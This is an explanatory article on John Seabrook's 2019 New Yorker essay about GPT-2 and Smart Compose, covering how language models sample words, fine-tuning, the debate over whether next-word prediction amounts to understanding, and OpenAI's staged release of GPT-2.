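# John Seabrook's "The Next Word": the 2019 New Yorker essay on GPT-2 and machine writing

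## The essay, the experiment and the technology behind them

"The Next Word: Where will predictive text take us?" is an essay by John Seabrook, a staff writer at The New Yorker. It was online by October 8, 2019, and appeared in the October 14 print issue. Seabrook writes about predictive text, software that offers the words a writer is likely to type next, and asks whether a machine could learn to write well enough for The New Yorker. To find out, he and a computer scientist used GPT-2, a program that the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI had announced in February 2019. They trained it further on the magazine's nonfiction and gave it the opening of a real article to finish.

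GPT-2 is a language model, a program that assigns a probability to each possible next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Smart Compose, the Gmail feature that suggests how to finish a sentence, also runs on a language model, and Seabrook used it for his own e-mail. The two systems use their probabilities differently, which explains much of what Seabrook saw.

### The e-mail and the archive

Seabrook was writing an e-mail to his son. He had typed "I am p" and meant to continue with "pleased" when Smart Compose suggested "proud of you". MetaFilter's discussion thread *The Quality of Mercy Is Not Strnen* (2019) opens with the passage in which he admits that he does not say this often enough and presses Tab to accept. He knew the software had not guessed his thought, but it bothered him that its wording was kinder than his own: "The creepy thing was that the machine was more thoughtful than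 I was."

The essay then turns to GPT-2, which Seabrook describes as "a kind of supercharged version of Smart Compose". In *MACHINE LEARN THE NEW YORKER?*, the engineer and blogger Simanaitis (2019) quotes that phrase and passages on OpenAI's founding in 2015 as a nonprofit, its decision to delay GPT-2's release, and the energy that large models consume. Seabrook cites researchers at UMass Amherst who estimated that training one gigantic neural net emits roughly as much carbon as five cars do in their lifetimes. He also compares GPT-2's one and a half billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) with the trillions of connections in a human brain, and writes that at the current growth in computing power neural nets could match the brain's raw capacity in five years. Equal counts would not imply equal abilities, because a parameter is a stored number and a synapse is a junction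 between living cells.

At several points in the online version of the article, readers could click "Read Predicted Text" to see a machine-made continuation and compare it with what Seabrook had written next. *GPT-2 and You* (Cohen, 2019) describes the feature as a computational autocomplete of the article's paragraphs. The linguist Mark Liberman, quoted in New Savanna's *GPT-2 sure demos impressively [be skeptical]* (2019), suspected that Seabrook had picked the better examples.

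In a more ambitious experiment, according to ArtsJournal's *A.I. Software Is Learning To Write Prose* (2019), Seabrook and the computer scientist fed the program the entire New Yorker nonfiction archive and then had it complete a real New Yorker article from its opening. One opening came from Lillian Ross's 1950 profile of Ernest Hemingway. Her first paragraph places the novelist on his farm outside Havana with his wife, nine servants, fifty-two cats, sixteen dogs, a couple of hundred pigeons and three cows.

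Steven Johnson reprints GPT-2's continuation in *The Writing On The Wall*, published in his newsletter, Adjacent Possible. In the continuation, a narrator walks up the path to the farm and sees a plump dog, then "a tiny cow of the same name" beside her. There is a puddle of red gravy in the front yard. Hemingway, who has black hair and a red beard, sits down in a lawn chair. He is wearing a tweed suit, with his waistcoat "in an overcoat with the body of a ship", and remarks in Italian on a scar.

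Most of this is grammatical, and it has the parts of a magazine profile in about the right order: the approach to the house, the animals, the clothes, the quotation. The farm, the dog and the cow all follow from Ross's paragraph, but the gravy does not. OpenAI's researchers already called such lapses "world modeling failures", meaning fluent sentences that describe something impossible or absurd, such as fires burning under water. Seabrook also noticed that the machine's text grew more erratic the longer it ran, a related weakness that a reader on MetaFilter picked up on. This happens partly because of how such a program chooses its words.

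### From probabilities to words

A language model treats a text as a sequence of units, w1, w2 and so on up to wn. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, start from a standard identity of probability theory. The probability of the whole sequence equals the product of the probabilities of its parts, each one conditional on everything before it:

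P(w1, …, wn) = P(w1) × P(w2 | w1) × P(w3 | w1, w2) × … × P(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

The vertical bar means "given". The identity is exact. It replaces the very hard question of how likely an essay is with many questions of the same form, each asking how likely a word is given the words before it. A program that can answer these questions can both score a text and write one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model completing "I am p" in Seabrook's e-mail gives "pleased" a probability of 0.5 and "proud" 0.4. After "proud" it gives "of" 0.9, and after "proud of" it gives "you" 0.8, so "proud of you" scores 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288. Because so many different things can follow "pleased", its best continuation might be "pleased to hear", at 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06. A program that took the likeliest word at each step would write "pleased", while one that compared whole phrases would offer "proud of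 you".

Smart Compose compares phrases in this way. GPT-2, as OpenAI ran it, samples words instead of looking for the best phrase. It draws each next word at random, weighted by probability, adds it to the text, computes new probabilities and draws again. Suppose the text so far is "Hemingway sat down in a" and only four words can follow. The figures are again invented.

| Next word | Model's probability | Top two only | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
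|---|---|---|---|---|
| chair | 50% | 62.5% | 68% | 38% |
| corner | 30% | 37.5% | 25% | 29% |
| hammock | 15% | 0 | 6% | 21% |
| puddle | 5% | 0 | 1% | 12% |

With plain sampling, the program has Hemingway sit down in a puddle one time in twenty. The third column shows top-k sampling, which keeps only the k most likely words (here two) and rescales their probabilities to add up to 100%. OpenAI used this method, with a larger k, for the samples it published. The last two columns show the effect of temperature, another common control. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results. A low temperature makes the most likely word even more likely and the prose safer and more repetitive, while a high one makes the prose livelier and stranger.

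Small risks add up over a long passage. If each word had a 5% chance of being absurd, a run of twenty words would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of containing at least one absurdity. The odd word then influences everything after it, so once there is a puddle of gravy in the yard, the program must continue a story that includes it. Strict settings reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because the probabilities themselves can be wrong.

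### Smart Compose: a model that has to be quick

Google launched Smart Compose in May 2018. Its engineers described the system in unusual detail in a blog post, *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018), and a conference paper, *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019). They used e-mails written by Gmail users, about 8 billion English messages after cleaning, with 80% for training and 20% for testing. They removed greetings, sign-offs and quoted messages, replaced rare words, personal names, phone numbers and addresses with neutral markers, and limited the vocabulary to the 50,000 most common English words.

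Besides the words already on the screen, the model uses the subject line, the message that the user is answering, the date and time, and the user's locale, which separates American from British spelling. Chen and colleagues list no input for the writer's state or for fatherhood, though Seabrook jokes that "proud of you" must be what most fathers in his state write to their sons. The model more likely suggested the phrase because "of you" so often follows "proud" in everyone's mail. Seabrook's own mail may also have influenced the suggestion, since Google had added a small personal model by 2019.

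The engineers designed the system around speed because it computes a new suggestion at almost every keystroke. They required 90% of responses to arrive in under 60 milliseconds; Wu's post gives 100 milliseconds as the ideal limit. They compared two families of neural network. A recurrent network processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer, the newer design, relates each word directly to all the earlier ones. The Transformers predicted better, as measured by log perplexity, which rises when a model gives low probability to the words people actually typed. The best Transformer scored 2.86, against 3.26 for a basic recurrent network that used the same context.

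Much of that advantage disappeared when the models made suggestions. Chen and colleagues measured how often the suggestions a model was confident enough to offer matched the user's text word for word. The basic recurrent network matched 67.0% of the time and a large Transformer 67.7%, but the Transformer took about four times as long per suggestion. The gap was far wider on five-word suggestions, 32% against 44%, but most suggestions are short. Google chose the recurrent design and ran it on its own specialised chips, which cut the average delay from hundreds of milliseconds to tens.

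These match rates cover only the times when Smart Compose offers a suggestion, so it is easy to read too much into them. When it suggests a single word, it is right about 85% of the time. The personal model, which Google trains on each user's recent sent mail, raised exact matches by about 10% and clicks on suggestions by about 6%, both in relative terms. Overall, the feature saved its users more than a billion typed characters a week.

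For privacy reasons, the researchers could not read the e-mails on which they trained the model. They also ran tests meant to ensure that it had memorised only common phrases used by several people, so that one user's secrets would not appear in another's suggestions. Tests for bias found that the model suggested "him" after a sentence about meeting an investor and "her" after one about a nurse. Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun.

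### GPT-2: the same task without the e-mail

Like Smart Compose, OpenAI's GPT-2 predicts the next word, but it lacks nearly everything else that tied Smart Compose to one use. It does not draw on a subject line, is not limited to one sentence, and did not have to respond within 60 milliseconds. GPT-2 is a Transformer trained on text from the open web.

Radford and colleagues wanted varied text of decent quality without paying people to sort it. They therefore collected web pages that users of Reddit, a discussion site, had linked to, keeping only those whose links had earned at least three "karma", Reddit's points for approval. After removing duplicates, they had slightly over 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, none of it from links posted after December 2017. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it. The collection is a broad sample of English, but it is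 skewed toward what Reddit's users liked to share.

OpenAI trained four versions of GPT-2, with 117, 345, 762 and 1,542 million parameters. The largest is the one that made headlines. All four divide text into tokens, which are whole common words or fragments of rarer ones, from a fixed vocabulary of 50,257. They can process at most 1,024 tokens at once, or about 750 English words, while New Yorker profiles run to many thousands. When a text exceeds the limit, the model loses access to the opening, so it can't refer to page one when continuing page four.

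GPT-2 learned grammar from examples, without rules written by programmers. In the older systems that Elkins and Chun of Kenyon College describe, programmers supplied formal grammars and long lists of hand-made rules, and the results were brittle. GPT-2's parameters start as random numbers. In training, the program assigns probabilities to the next token of a real text, compares them with the actual next token, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have made that token more probable. It repeats this over the whole collection. If plural subjects usually take plural verbs in 8 million documents, parameters that favour plural verbs after plural subjects give better predictions, so training moves towards them.

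A simpler way to predict the next word is to use a table of frequencies, as the mathematician Claude Shannon tried in the 1940s. Joho the Blog's *Automating our hardest things* contrasts Shannon's method, which counted which words follow which in short sequences, with GPT-2's network, which can weigh the entire preceding context. Tables fail because there are too many possible sequences. With 50,257 tokens, there are about 127 trillion sequences of three, and most sensible sequences of twenty have never occurred anywhere. A network with 1.5 billion parameters cannot store them all, so it has to rely on regularities that also apply to new sentences.

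OpenAI was fairly candid about how well the model worked when it announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Getting a good sample took a few tries. About half the samples were reasonable on topics that the training text covered well, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, but the model could do badly on technical or obscure subjects. OpenAI had also chosen its published examples by hand.

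### What fine-tuning does

Out of the box, GPT-2 writes like the web. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller, chosen body of text, is how Seabrook and his collaborator tried to make it write like The New Yorker. The procedure is short:

1. Start from the finished model, with all its parameters as web training left them.
2. Feed it passages from the chosen text and let it assign probabilities to each next token, as before.
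3. Compare these with the real next tokens and adjust the parameters by small amounts.
4. Repeat, and stop before the model starts to recite the passages.

The New Yorker prints "coöperate" with two dots over the second "o". A model trained on web text would assign that spelling a probability near zero. Training it further on enough passages from the magazine's archive raises the probability, and the spelling begins to appear in generated text. In the same way, the model's sentence length can change, as can where it places quotations and how often it describes a subject's clothes.

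Fine-tuning changes the values of the parameters but not their number, the vocabulary, the limit of 1,024 tokens or the task. It also adds no library of articles for the program to consult, and no step that checks a statement against one. The fine-tuned model chooses a name or a date by the same random draw it uses for any other word. It writes in the style of the archive but keeps much of what it learned from pages linked from Reddit.

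Fine-tuning can bring out formal patterns that seemed beyond the standard GPT-2. Slate Star Codex's *Gwern's AI-Generated Poetry* recounts that its writer had failed to get rhyme or metre out of the standard model and concluded that a program which had never heard a sound could not manage them. The independent researcher Gwern then retrained a small version on 117 megabytes of English poetry, about a three-hundredth of the original training text, and it produced both. However, rhyme and metre are regularities in the text itself, unlike the question of whether there is gravy in Hemingway's yard.

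Published accounts of the New Yorker experiment omit several details. ArtsJournal does not name the computer scientist or say how many articles, or which years, the "entire" archive included. The accounts also give no sampling settings and no count of discarded attempts. Stephen Marche, in a 2021 New Yorker article excerpted by The Teeming Brain (2021), writes that the GPT-2 Seabrook tried had 1.5 billion parameters, but it is unclear whether this figure describes the fine-tuned model or only GPT-2 in general. An experiment at that size would have needed OpenAI's help, because the company had shared the full version only with selected partners when the essay came out.

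Johnson's newsletter doesn't specify whether the Hemingway passage came from the fine-tuned model or the standard one, either. If it came from the fine-tuned model, and the archive really was complete, then Ross's profile was probably in the training text, and the program wrote a continuation nothing like hers despite having already processed the original.

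## Whether predicting the next word amounts to understanding

Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, told Seabrook that if a machine like GPT-2 had enough data and computing power to predict the next word perfectly, "that would be the equivalent of understanding." Seabrook also consulted the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, who thought GPT-2 was not doing what people do with language at all. A few months later, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and former student of Pinker's, quoted Sutskever's sentence in his 2020 essay for The Gradient, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, and called it "fundamentally misguided".

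### What perfect prediction would take

A perfect predictor would give each possible next word its true probability, given everything that came before. It could not name the next word every time, because the text so far often leaves it open. After "my sister's name is", for example, there are hundreds of candidates.

Sutskever made his best case for the claim three years later, in Clearer Thinking's *What, if anything, do AIs understand?* (2022). Suppose a system has processed a mystery novel up to the point on the last page where the detective is about to name the culprit, and must predict the name. Grammar can't identify the right name, and word frequencies don't help much, because every suspect has been in the book from the start. To favour the right name, the system must somehow have kept track of motives, alibis and who was in which room. If it can do that, Sutskever argues, it has understood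 something significant about the novel.

No real computer could hold a table of texts big enough that it might predict the next word just as well without understanding anything. A working predictor must therefore rely on something shorter, and Sutskever is betting that the shortest option is a description of the world that produced the text.

A more serious difficulty is that predicting the culprit's name has little effect on a model's training score. For each actual word, training penalises the model by −log2 of the probability it gave that word, measured in bits. Take a novel of 80,000 words with six suspects (the numbers are invented). A model that can't tell who did it gives each suspect one chance in six, so its penalty at the crucial word is 2.58 bits. A model that has worked it out gives the culprit 90%, and its penalty is 0.15 bits, which is 2.43 lower. If the average penalty is 5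 bits per word, the total for the book is 400,000, so a model could come extremely close to the best possible score without solving the murder. In fairness to Sutskever, a model that suspects the butler also predicts his evasive answers in chapter four a little better, and a large collection of text contains many such places. These improvements add up, but they may come late, after the model has learned nearly everything that is easier to learn.

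So it matters how good the prediction has to be, and Sutskever has not always put this the same way. In 2019 he said "perfectly", and in 2022 "really, really well". In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality" behind it. The 2019 version is hard to refute but reveals little about any existing machine, while the 2023 version is about real systems, so evidence can count against it. Sutskever also conceded to Clearer Thinking that understanding is a "nebulous" concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a network predicts text.

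### Pinker's reply and Marcus's tests

Pinker described GPT-2's prose to Seabrook as "superficially plausible gobbledygook." He said the program does not keep track of how a sentence began, so its later words may not agree grammatically with the earlier ones. He also said that real language expresses ideas. A speaker turns "a meaning plus a communicative intent" into words, and a listener works back from the words to the meaning and intent, whereas GPT-2 only turns words into more words.

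Pinker was mistaken that GPT-2 forgets how a sentence began. Its limit of 1,024 tokens leaves room for the start of almost any sentence, and Marcus himself lists its nearly flawless grammar among its strengths. Pinker's point about meaning and intent is much harder to answer. When the program put Hemingway's waistcoat in an overcoat with the body of a ship, it wasn't trying to tell anyone anything. Sutskever would presumably answer as he did to Patel, that people write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor has to work these out from the text. That would make the machine something like Pinker's listener, but it would not obviously give it a speaker's intent, since a novelist can work out what a murderer wants without wanting it.

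"Prediction is a component of comprehension, not the whole thing," Marcus writes. People expect "blue" after "the sky is", and they process the word faster because they expected it. But they also understand sentences that surprise them. Shakespeare's audience probably did not expect the comparison with a summer's day, but they understood it.

Marcus's example shows that people can understand words they did not predict, but it does not refute Sutskever's claim that a machine could not predict perfectly without understanding. Even a perfect predictor would have given "summer's day" a low probability. Marcus makes a stronger argument when he says that comprehension means interpretation, above all keeping track of objects and events over time, and that GPT-2 could not do this.

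Marcus tested GPT-2 by giving it the start of a passage and letting it continue. When the passage described two trophies on a table and then added another, GPT-2 gave the total as five. When it described four plates with one cookie on each, GPT-2 counted 24 cookies, "5 as a topping and 2 as the filling". Marcus had posted similar failures in October 2019, and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had attributed them to a quirk of numbers, which nobody had specifically trained the network to handle. Marcus therefore tried questions without arithmetic and found that GPT-2 still failed more often than not.

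The best known of these concern home towns. GPT-2 completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek". It gave Italian for Rome, Portuguese for Rio de Janeiro and Mandarin for Shanghai, which Marcus found astonishing in a program with no database linking places to languages. He then tried five smaller or less obvious places, and the program gave the language he expected only for Figueres, in Spain. It gave Creole for Mykonos, Spanish for Cleveland and Trenton, and English for Hamburg.

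Three of those four answers may not be failures, because they are reasonable predictions of what people write. People from Cleveland rarely announce that they speak fluent English, so one who mentions a fluent language may well mean Spanish, and a person from Hamburg may well mean English. The fourth answer, Creole for Mykonos, is wrong. GPT-2 also gave some wrong answers in a stricter version of the test, where Marcus stated in the prompt that a man came from Delphi and that Delphi was in Greece. In three attempts, it had the man speaking Greek, Latin and "Coptic Arabic".

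Part of that variation comes from sampling, since a single draw is weak evidence of the probability the program assigned to the right answer. Marcus also chose which examples to print, as OpenAI did with its more flattering ones. A better measure is the pilot benchmark that Marcus presented at the NeurIPS conference in December 2019, on which GPT-2 scored about 20.6%. His essay gives neither the number of questions nor a human score, so the figure supports little more than the conclusion that GPT-2 was unreliable.

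Still, the trophy test is strong evidence that GPT-2 did not understand what it wrote. Any sensible text would continue with "three", so GPT-2 failed at prediction as well as comprehension. The test is therefore very weak evidence against Sutskever's claim that a machine would understand if it predicted the next word well enough, because GPT-2 did not predict that well.

In *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019) attributes such failures to a lack of background knowledge. Someone who reads that Susan went to the doctor and got a flu shot can picture the waiting room, the rolled-up sleeve and the ache on the drive home. The reader also knows, without being told, that Susan did not give herself the shot and does not live at the doctor's office. In Mitchell's view GPT-2, which once produced the claim that boiling water turns into iced water, has "no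 world models whatsoever". That seems stronger than her evidence supports, since she also writes that nobody yet knew how much of the deeper meaning of language such networks capture.

### What GPT-2's fluency is evidence for

The blogger nostalgebraist, who worked in AI and had enthusiastically read Pinker and Marcus as a teenager, thought both men were ignoring a remarkable discovery in their own field. In the early 2000s, no program could handle English in general. Academic models handled one phenomenon at a time, such as the past tense, and Marcus had reviewed 21 networks built for the past tense alone. Commercial translation programs were famous for their blunders. GPT-2 handled syntax, idiom, tone and style together, and after further training on Vladimir Nabokov's books, it produced sentences that nostalgebraist thought would have been good if Nabokov had written them.

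The argument then becomes a dilemma. In September 2019 Marcus had written that deep learning has no direct way of handling compositionality, the building of a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts. If good writing requires compositionality, then GPT-2 must have it in some form, even if nobody can point to it in the network, and Marcus's own 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, had argued that some neural networks manipulate symbols without appearing to. If GPT-2 lacks compositionality, then much of what linguists thought essential to language is possible without it, which nobody in 2001 would have believed.

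This seems right, but it supports Sutskever less than one might expect. Nostalgebraist grants that GPT-2 "doesn't know anything" and has no common sense, but argues that people who study language should want to know how so much competence can exist without knowledge. GPT-2 can't show that brains produce sentences in the same way. Nostalgebraist found its results equivocal on the wug test, which asks children for the plural of a made-up noun. According to the episode notes for *Language, Cognition, and the Limits of LLMs* (2026), the linguist Tal Linzen has found that improvements in next-word prediction make a model's behaviour less like that of human readers.

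Linguists eventually took up the subject. In 2026 *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published an eighty-page debate about it. *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) opened the debate, and commentaries by others filled about half the pages.

### People play the guessing game

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) found that people are worse than GPT-2 at guessing the next word, even though they can count trophies. This suggests that predicting well is not the same as understanding. The researchers recruited sixty people, some from their own laboratory and some from a Facebook group, and paid them $30 an hour. The participants worked through random passages of OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. At each step they guessed the next token, saw the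 right answer and moved on.

The players were right on 29% of their 18,530 guesses. GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, was right 56% of the time on the same text. An open model with 125 million parameters, about the size of the smallest GPT-2, beat every player. Practice did not seem to help. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

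Some of the gap may exist because the players had not studied how GPT-2 splits words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably.

Models are also trained to spread probability over all 50,000 or so tokens, rather than to make a single best guess. People can't write down 50,000 probabilities, so the researchers devised a second game. They showed 54 people the start of a text and two possible next tokens, one of them real, and asked how likely each was compared with the other. These ratios are enough to calculate the probability a player gives the real token. If only three tokens could follow, and a player thought the other two were half and a quarter as likely as the real one, that probability would be 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. To avoid asking about every token, the researchers drew the rival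 tokens from the smallest GPT-2 and corrected for that choice.

They then converted the results into perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average surprise in bits. A perplexity of 20 means being as unsure, on average, as when choosing among twenty equally likely tokens. People again did worse than the smallest GPT-2. This result is shakier than the first. Some players found the scoring confusing, they could choose among only eleven ratios, and people are generally poor at quantifying their own uncertainty. The result also conflicts with Claude Shannon's 1950 estimate, which implies a perplexity between 7 and 60 for people. The forum post that preceded the paper, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, suggests that Shannon's subjects, his wife Mary and the engineer Barnard Oliver, may have been better at the game.

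The comparison weakens the loose version of Sutskever's claim. If average success at prediction measured understanding, a model with 125 million parameters would understand web pages better than the people who read them. Shlegeris and colleagues explain why success at prediction can differ from understanding. A writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor must allow for every plausible one, including differences in wording that don't affect the meaning. Some predictions also depend on facts that few people know. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) similarly argues that models may owe part of their lead to stored knowledge, and that a system can beat people at prediction and still plan badly.

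The 56% accuracy doesn't refute Sutskever's original claim, since it is far from perfect and the remaining errors may well include the places where understanding matters. But perfect prediction now seems a strange standard, because people come nowhere near it and so their understanding cannot consist in it. Marcus had made this point, and I think he was right in substance, even though his Shakespeare example failed.

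### From GPT-2 to the Riemann hypothesis

The sceptics' examples might support two claims that are easily confused. The first is that GPT-2 did not understand what it wrote. That was correct on any test that requires a stable picture of a situation, and nostalgebraist did not dispute it. The second is that no system trained to predict words could ever understand what it writes. GPT-2's performance in 2019 could not establish that, and what later systems have done makes it much harder to believe.

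On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed the next day that all the steps were valid.

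Alpöge's letter, excerpted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives some idea of who did what. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered the work to the corresponding situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says that one of Claude's suggestions, the length of a chain of constructions called theta lifts, is enough to make mathematicians fall out of their chairs. This is hard to describe as shuffling phrases from the training text. In Marcus's 2020 essay, by contrast, GPT-2 could not conclude that A is bigger than C from "A is bigger than B" and "B is bigger than C".

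But the proof does not show that prediction was responsible. Claude's training began with next-word prediction, as GPT-2's did, and went on to reinforcement learning. In that later stage, a model attempts problems, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more probable. The model still gives a probability to each next token, but the target is now whatever earns the score instead of whatever a person had written next. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, Sutskever remarked that companies were by then using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for the initial training.

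Claude also had Lean, which rejects any invalid step, so Claude could make many mistakes on the way to a correct proof. Measuring how much prediction contributes by itself would require testing the same model on the same problems, without tools, before and after reinforcement learning. The Riemann proof shows that a system built on next-word prediction can reason its way to something new, but it leaves open whether prediction alone would have been enough.

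Marcus has more or less moved to the narrower view. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but gives much of the credit to Alpöge's guidance, to Lean and to mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that people built over years. He expects little of this to carry over to medicine or business, where no program can certify an answer, and compares the proof to the chess computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov.

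His point about checking is good, and Williams also wonders whether systems that solve the hardest mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. The comparison with Deep Blue is weaker, because Deep Blue could only play chess and Claude is a general language model. Marcus also says that he has heard of no new techniques in the proof, which is hard to reconcile with Alpöge's letter. He repeats Alpöge's figure of 250,000 pages, which Alpöge later admitted was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the length as 60,000 pages, which mathematicians still find almost unreadable.

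Marcus's preferred remedy is a hybrid of neural networks and explicit rules. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), he still described language models as efficient at recognising patterns and inefficient at reasoning. He can fairly count the combination of Claude and Lean as such a hybrid, though it was Claude that proposed the steps for Lean to check.

Pinker's view has shifted too. In Conversations with Tyler's *Steven Pinker on Coordination, Common Knowledge, and the Retreat of Liberal Enlightenment* (2025), he says that language models can do more than he would have guessed from how they are built. He no longer calls them forgetful, and he credits them with taking in some of what linguists know, for instance by relating words far apart in a sentence. But he notes that they train on the equivalent of 30,000 years of listening, while a child can speak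 at two. He takes this and their tendency to make things up as signs that they do something human-like in a very different way from the brain. They could work differently and still understand a good deal. Chen, Grimm and colleagues write in *Machine understanding*, a review for cognitive scientists, that large language models appear to have some understanding of language.

Sutskever has since become less confident in scale. He had told Seabrook that with enough computing power and data GPT-2 would "do amazing things". In November 2025, by then at a new company, Safe Superintelligence, he told Patel that models generalise poorly. He suspected that developers were choosing their reinforcement training with published tests in mind, which would help explain why models did so well on the tests and less well in use. The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling would keep producing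 improvements but that "something important" would still be missing. He has not withdrawn what he said about perfect prediction, but he no longer seems to think that more data and computing power will be enough to achieve it.

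## Whether OpenAI was right to hold GPT-2 back

When Seabrook's essay appeared in October 2019, anyone could download a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters, but only OpenAI and a few partners had the full version, which was twice that size. OpenAI published the full version on November 5, as The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019) confirms. This completed what OpenAI called a staged release, in which it put out larger and larger versions over nine months while watching for misuse.

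| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI provided |
|---|---|---|
| February 14 | 124 million | A technical paper and the code for sampling |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, a simple detector, and access to the two larger versions for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | A model legal agreement for sharing, and a first report on the release |
| November 5 | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a stronger detector |

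(OpenAI at first gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller models.)

OpenAI introduced the staged release in May. In February it had announced only that it would not release the trained model, the training text or the training code, and that it would discuss the matter again in six months.

People can already write fake news and fraudulent e-mails, but OpenAI's main worry was that a program could produce them by the thousand. The risks it listed were misleading articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam. It also wanted to study each version before publishing the next, and it hoped to start a discussion about when AI researchers should publish at all. Biologists and security researchers had long discussed that question in their own fields. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The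 announcement does not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release", which people have associated with GPT-2 ever since.

### The case for releasing it at once

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*. They complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. AI researchers normally share their trained models, which lets others check the results and build on them. With GPT-2, outsiders could test only the smallest version and had to judge the largest from samples that OpenAI had picked.

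These complaints partly conflict. If GPT-2 was nothing special, there was little to fear from it, but researchers also lost little by waiting. The digital-rights group EFF made a more careful criticism. It left open whether OpenAI should have withheld the model but objected to how OpenAI did so, particularly the risk of hinting at dangers without giving evidence for them.

*The Gradient*, an online magazine about AI, published articles on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* argued for release, while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. The second article addressed a popular comparison with Photoshop, which had made it easy to fake pictures without bringing down society. It replied that fake media had never been so easy to produce, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

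Another argument for openness was that it would protect people. The developers of GROVER, a program similar to GPT-2 that writes fake news, found that their largest model could recognise GROVER's articles with 92% accuracy. They concluded that the best defence against a text generator is the generator itself, which is a reason to publish it. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) got a different result in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the episode. Their best detector used RoBERTa, a model not designed for generating text, and it consistently beat detectors of the same size built from GPT-2. In May, OpenAI had also published about 250,000 sample outputs for each model and sampling method, so outsiders could train a detector without the full generator.

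The most practical objection to holding GPT-2 back was that others could soon replicate it. OpenAI knew this in February, and by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. The engineer Chip Huyen, then at Nvidia, said in 2019 that staged release was not particularly useful for work so easy to replicate, though it might set a precedent.

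Although others could build a language model as large as the full GPT-2, none was public by August, about six months after OpenAI withheld it, partly because other developers chose to hold back too. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had intended to publish his replication but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, kept back some of its own models, and GROVER's developers also released theirs in stages.

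After that, the argument for holding GPT-2 back no longer held. Students at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that they could, and by November other groups had released models larger than OpenAI's. OpenAI acknowledged this in its final post and explained that it had kept to its schedule to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". The last few weeks of the delay probably protected nobody, and testing a release process, though a reasonable aim, is a much weaker reason to wait than preventing harm.

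### Would readers have noticed?

Mark Liberman doubted that GPT-2 posed much danger. In a comment on Seabrook's essay, quoted in *GPT-2 sure demos impressively [be skeptical]*, he suspected that malicious fakes would "routinely exhibit significant 'world modelling failures'", absurdities like the gravy in Hemingway's yard. If he was right, such errors would make the fakes unconvincing.

Liberman's objection works better for long texts than for short ones, and much of what OpenAI feared, such as abuse and spam, is short. Suppose, for illustration, that one word in 200 introduces an absurdity. A 500-word article would then have about a 92% chance of containing at least one, while a 20-word post would have about a 10% chance.

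It also assumes that readers who come across something absurd will draw the right conclusion. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested how credible people found GPT-2's news stories. They gave the program the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article, had each of the three larger versions write 20 continuations, and picked the most readable three or four. About 66% of readers found the 355-million-parameter version's stories credible. For the two largest versions the figure was around 75%, statistically similar to that for the real article. In an earlier comparison, which OpenAI reported in August, the figures were 72% for GPT-2 and 83% for the Times.

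Picking the best stories by hand makes GPT-2 look better than it was, although a propagandist could do the same. For a second study Kreps and McCain therefore replaced the human editor with a script, which only screened out obvious debris such as advertisements. They tested many more outputs and combined ratings of clarity, accuracy and believability into a score out of 10:

| Version | Credibility score |
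|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 |
| 774 million | 6.72 |
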